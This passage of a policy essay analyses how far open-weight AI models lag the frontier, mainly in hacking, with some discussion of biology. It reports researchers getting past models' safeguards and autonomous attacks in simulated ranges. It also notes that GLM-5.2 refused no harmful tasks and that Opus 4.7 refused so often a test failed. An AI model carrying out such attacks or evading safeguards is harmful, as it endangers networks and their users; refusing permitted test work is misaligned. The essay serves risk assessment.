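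The split cannot detect another version of the problem. A model may be genuinely worse at mathematics than its developer's usual standard, perhaps because of a training mistake, and its successor may return to that standard. This would look like catching up with a rival even if the rival made no difference. Consistent with this, once Raman and colleagues accounted for how good the old model was in a category, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. The study is good evidence that developers repair their weak subjects, but much weaker evidence that trailing developers are closing in on the leaders.

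### How faster progress shortens the lag

Even if a lag really is shrinking, trailing developers may not have gained ground, because the formula ln(*R*) / *g* also gives a shorter lag when both sides speed up.

This could explain the halving that Cloutier and colleagues found. They report that frontier releases came an average of 120 days apart in the reasoning era and 51 days apart in the agent era. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era, or about two frontier releases, and 4.8 to six months in the agent era, or about three. Measured in releases, then, they took longer to catch up. Releases are a rough unit, since a company that releases models more often may improve them less each time, but the comparison shows how the lag can shorten while the lead holds steady or grows.

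Task length shows more clearly how much capability a lag in months represents. If the longest task a model can complete half the time doubles every *D* months, then a lag of *L* months means that the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. METR reported in November 2026 that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a four-month lag means tasks about 2.2 times as long. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, the same lag would mean tasks only about 1.5 times as long. If the doubling time then fell from seven months to 3.6, trailing developers would have to cut their lag from four months to about two to keep the difference at 1.5 times. As thezvi says of Kimi K3, open models are fewer months behind than before, but the months are "denser".

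Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed models by 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these estimates mean that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. With METR's newer, shorter doubling time, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

Mozilla also found a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But 3.9 months is slightly longer than METR's latest figure of 3.6, which comes largely from frontier models, so open models may no longer be improving faster. METR has tested few of the relevant models. According to a commenter on the LessWrong study, the newest Chinese model METR had measured by spring 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2 from November 2025. Its time horizon of 58 minutes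 roughly matched that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

The formula also allows a rough check on whether *R* has changed. According to nostalgebraist, frontier progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in late 2024. If trailing developers had sped up equally and *R* had stayed the same, their lag should eventually have halved. Instead, Epoch AI's average lag rose from about three months to four, and the gap in the LessWrong study grew. This weakly suggests that the leaders gained more from the speed-up, at least at first, but Epoch AI's earlier average is uncertain and mixes periods before and after the change.

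### Attributing the lag to enhancements

A measured lag is the net result of everything both sides do, so even a constant lag is ambiguous. In the hypothetical case with a tenfold compute gap and a 12-month lag, suppose the leader buys extra chips that would, on their own, raise *R* to 20 and the lag to 15.6 months within a year. If the measured lag is still 12 months, the follower must have made up a factor of two in some other way. Better enhancements, distillation or more efficient pre-training could each have done this. Neither an unchanged lag nor a shorter one is therefore enough to establish whether enhancements helped trailing developers.

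Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train V3, released in December 2024, and 4.2 × 10^24 to train V3.2, released a year later. Compute rose by only about a quarter, but the ECI score rose by 13 points, from 133.1 to 146.5. Training on a larger scale cannot explain much of that gain. The data don't show what explains the rest, but reasoning training probably accounts for a large part of the gain, and better data and distillation may also have contributed.

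Whether this brought DeepSeek closer to the frontier depends on the starting point. At release, V3 was almost ten points behind the best closed model, OpenAI's o1 (142.8), and V3.2 was seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro, the best closed model by then. But o1 was a reasoning model and V3 was not. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025, also a reasoning model, was only five points behind o3, then the leader. The gap therefore narrowed by almost three points if measured from V3 but widened by about two if measured from the updated R1. In both cases DeepSeek improved a great deal with little extra training compute, while the closed frontier improved by a similar amount.

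The Kimi models are harder to interpret because Moonshot changed the base model, the design and the reinforcement learning between K2.6 and K3. Even K3.1 Pro, which kept K3's base model, does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

scaling01 lists several other explanations for the rapid progress of Chinese models on the Intelligence Index. Following a path that someone else has found is easier than finding it, reinforcement learning suits the skills that the index tests, and distillation probably helps. Looking only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies also makes the group look better than it is. scaling01 suspects that all of these play a part and does not estimate how much each contributes.

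thezvi offers one judgment about the division, that K3's post-training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training. If that is right, enhancements spread to trailing developers faster than the ability to build a strong base model. But this is an impression of one model, and popular tests could create the same impression by rewarding the skills that reinforcement learning improves most.

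## Why trailing developers can reach dangerous capability levels even if the gap stays the same

A trailing developer that never narrows the gap can still reach a dangerous level of capability, because its models keep improving while the level that counts as dangerous stays fixed. It just gets there later than the leader. If anyone can download a model good enough to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital gains little from the existence of a better model elsewhere.

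### A timeline with a constant gap

Suppose the leader's capability score rises by two points a month. The best open-weight model is always 12 points behind, and the best model that runs on a home computer is always 24 points behind. Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous at 160 points.

| Month | Leader | Best open-weight model | Best model on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 138 | 126 |
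| 5 | **160** | 148 | 136 |
| 11 | 172 | **160** | 148 |
| 17 | 184 | 172 | **160** |

The leader crosses the threshold in month 5, the open-weight model in month 11 and the model on a home computer in month 17, although neither gap changes. An enhancement that added four points to every model would bring all three dates forward by two months and leave the gaps unchanged. An enhancement can therefore hasten misuse even if it helps every developer equally.

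In Pilz and colleagues' model, by the time falling costs (the access effect) let smaller companies develop a dangerous "Capability X", the large investors in compute have discovered a more dangerous "Capability Y". In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term *critical period* for the time between a leader developing a capability and many poorer groups reproducing it.

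### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Hacking is the dangerous capability with the best public measurements. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the closed frontier models. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

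AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

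The second kind of test was a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. In a range called The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even at its release. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long job, even if it knows enough about security to continue.

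The open-weight models were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its own costs may have differed.

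AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the ranges are easier to attack than a well-protected network, since they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results also do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps AISI saw in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

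American government testers at CAISI reached a similar figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its general ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. But GLM-5.2 was still far behind the frontier on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

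### Kimi K3: well behind, but able to finish an attack

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 after its launch in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates K3 above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest frontier models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, those American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did not gain full control in any.

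Although K3 was well behind the frontier, it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. No model could do this at the start of the year. Mythos Preview was the first, in April, about three months before Moonshot launched K3. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker may not need to succeed reliably. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which the simulation does not include.

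*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, gives another example of a follower reaching a fixed level. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Closed models first solved some of the scenarios in early 2026, and K3 solved some a few months later. Irregular thinks K3 still trails more because it is worse at staying coherent and recovering from setbacks over a long operation than because it knows less about security.

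### Later estimates of the hacking lag

By October, GLM-5.3 had become the best open-weight model on the hacking version of Epoch AI's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap is based on this comparison. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

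A separate study by Lyptus Research measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months across 291 tasks.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
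|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, task length | Open models as a group | Closed models as a group | 5.7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

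Barry counts back from mid-October, about seven weeks after Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, while AISI measures the time between release dates, so Barry's figure is not evidence that the lag grew after July. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was about five months behind. All these lags are longer than the 93 days Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index in December, though the tests and models differ.

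Faster progress by both frontier and trailing developers could also explain why AISI's estimate of the lag fell. The midpoint of its range went from 8 months to 5.5. If both groups' effective compute grew about 45% faster, the lag would shrink by that much even if the ratio between them stayed the same. AISI did see rapid progress at the frontier up to February 2026. Whether the ratio narrowed or progress sped up, defenders would have two and a half months less to prepare.

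### Crossing a threshold without a new base model

Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by enhancement, two months after GLM-5.2. The two share a base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

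Anthropic's researchers think GLM-5.3 has reached a level of cyber capability that worried them in April. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and says GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has argued for restricting such models, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Epoch AI's index still puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result in its tests for an openly available model but short of the leading models.

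Moonshot's models show that a developer can improve a model's hacking ability without aiming to. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained on all the available data solved 90.5%. According to Maier, Moonshot says hacking ability rose steadily with more post-training because the general data contained security material and the reinforcement learning included some security tasks.

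Giving a model more compute while it works can also push it past a threshold. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the fivefold budget equaled about ten months of progress, longer than any of the lags in the table. The study's token-budget figures are for a closed model, and weaker models may gain less from extra tokens, as they do from some scaffolds.

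A safety test at release is less reassuring than it looks for open-weight models, because other people can keep improving a released model with better scaffolds, more fine-tuning or larger budgets, and the developer cannot recall it. A model that is safely below a dangerous capability threshold at release could cross it a year later without the developer doing anything.

### From large servers to home computers

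The number of people who can use a dangerous model depends on the hardware it needs. Few criminals own the 64 or more AI chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. But smaller models catch up with older large ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

If hacking followed the same pattern, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would run on a home computer by about April 2027. That is far from certain, because the finding concerns general performance on benchmarks, where small distilled models tend to look better than they are in ordinary use. Long attacks also use a lot of tokens, so a home computer that processed 500 tokens a second would need more than two days for a single run of the length AISI allows on its ranges.

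An attacker can rent more powerful machines. A full-length run on AISI's range cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. But a private machine adds secrecy, because no company sees the requests. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks secrecy matters more to criminals than having the best model. In Saxe's view, most of the criminal economy is not limited by any single difficult task, so a fairly good agent that helps with many tasks in private could change it a great deal. If that is right, the threshold for serious misuse is below Mythos Preview's level, and open-weight models had already reached it by June 2026.

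### Biology

There is much less evidence on biological weapons. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test with it.

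CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about safeguards but only weak evidence about capability.

General science tests suggest that factual knowledge is no longer much of a barrier for open-weight models. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test that includes biology, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Mythos Preview. However, these scores are close to the test's ceiling, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from laboratory work. None of these results shows that an open-weight model is capable enough to make a biological attack more likely to succeed.

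In biology, there is also less reason to expect leading AI developers to provide a warning. Pilz and colleagues note that some specialised biological models need little compute. They estimate that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein predictor, took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 the same year. In the "meek models" example, $1,000 buys that much compute. Expertise and data may still be scarce, but a compute advantage would not guarantee that a large company found a biological danger first.

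### Whether a test result means real harm

A model that passes a hacking test may still make little difference to crime. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a commentary from September, the security practitioner Sanabria (2026) saw good evidence that attackers use AI for deceptive messages, for copying websites and for parts of their operations. But Sanabria had not seen an increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws, although using such flaws is the skill that many hacking benchmarks measure. Attackers want easy money, and flaws that are years old still work well enough. However, Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to carry out an entire attack.

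Nathan Lambert went further in early October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but more as an acceleration than a sudden change.

Later that month, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software was disclosed and large hacks were reported. People began to call these events "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. He no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period, but still stresses that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm.

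Criminals take time to adopt new tools, so a quiet September was weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was harmless. A surge in disclosures is ambiguous because defenders also disclose the flaws they find. Data on successful attacks, and on the models attackers used, would be needed to tell whether crossing the benchmark level had mattered.

The laboratory evidence has become more convincing, though. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of compute each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users had received them. Firefox has about 200 million users, although a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

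### Holding a capability back

A developer can also try to stay below a threshold. Moonshot removed security-related data from K3.1 Pro's mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept general programming tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the version trained with that data.

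The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still solved almost two and a half times as many tasks as K3, so the rest of the training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. Maier similarly points out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. People who download it can also fine-tune it, which might restore some of the missing skill for much less than Moonshot spent on the original training.

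One company's restraint also does little if its rivals don't follow. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% on the same test for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash. An attacker who wanted the most capable open-weight model could choose DeepSeek's instead. Every developer near a threshold would have to hold back to delay the date when open-weight models cross it.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Despite the word "absolute", this standard is relative to what other models can already do. Maier reports that Moonshot justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Keeping to that rule would give defenders some warning, but the hacking ability of Moonshot's open-weight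 models could still rise without limit, as long as closed models improved first.

It also treats closed and open-weight models as equally available to attackers. The developer of a closed model can update its safeguards and ban users who misuse it. These safeguards are imperfect. The testing group Far.ai found hundreds of ways around those of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. But a developer can fix a closed model after such a discovery, whereas someone running downloaded weights can remove the safeguards.

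Z.ai instead withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners access first and strengthened the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attempts never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's limits on access were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

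Governments may impose stronger limits. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The proposals were still open for public comment, but if the final rules cover open weights, Chinese developers might have to remove more hacking ability than Moonshot did, or keep some models closed.

### Warning time and stronger defences

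The relative gap still matters for safety because it determines how much warning time defenders get. Pilz and colleagues argue that leading companies should use that time to test for dangerous capabilities, tell governments about them and help build defences. Helen Toner calls this interval an *adaptation buffer* and thinks society should use it to prepare for capabilities that will eventually spread.

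Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August, almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's two-week delay therefore added only about a tenth to defenders' warning time.

Defenders seem to have gained much less extra time to prepare from Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability than the size of the jump implied, partly because Z.ai made a jump of its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to reach its level, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came within five points of Mythos Preview in under five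 months.

If the capability gap stays the same, faster progress shortens the time lag, which gives defenders less warning. In the timeline at the start of this section, defenders have six months between the leader crossing the threshold and the open-weight model crossing it. If every developer improved at four points a month instead of two, defenders would have three months.

Defenders can also move the threshold. Suppose their work raises the score that an attacker's model needs by *d* points a month, while the follower gains *b* points a month from a starting point *S* points below the threshold. Then

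warning time = *S* / (*b* − *d*)

If *S* is 12 and *b* is two, raising the threshold by one point a month would extend the warning from six to 12 months. Raising it by two points a month would mean the follower never crosses it. A fixed threshold is a simplification for hacking, because a flaw stops being useful once everyone has repaired it.

But finding flaws is faster than repairing them everywhere. The attacks on Firefox worked because users had not yet received fixes that Mozilla had already written. If AI helps defenders publish many more fixes, attackers will have many more flaws to exploit before users' software is updated. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

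The gap also determines whether defenders have better tools than attackers. In the Lyptus study, open models lagged closed ones by about 5.7 months, and the length of hacking tasks that models could handle doubled in about the same time, so closed models could handle tasks about twice as long. A defender with the stronger model might find a flaw before an attacker with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even if the models became equally good, large companies could still defend more effectively by running many more copies.

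Better tools help defenders less in fields where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biology is one of these fields, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a biological agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A longer warning would still help governments in such cases, for example by giving them time to restrict access to compute.

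A stronger model also does not protect people who cannot use it. Z.ai criticised Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools too. Open-weight models can fill part of that need. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. If a leading developer restricts a model for longer to slow its spread, most defenders spend more of the warning period without it.

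The next warning period has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, tested without their safeguards against hacking, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could do the same in the first half of 2027.
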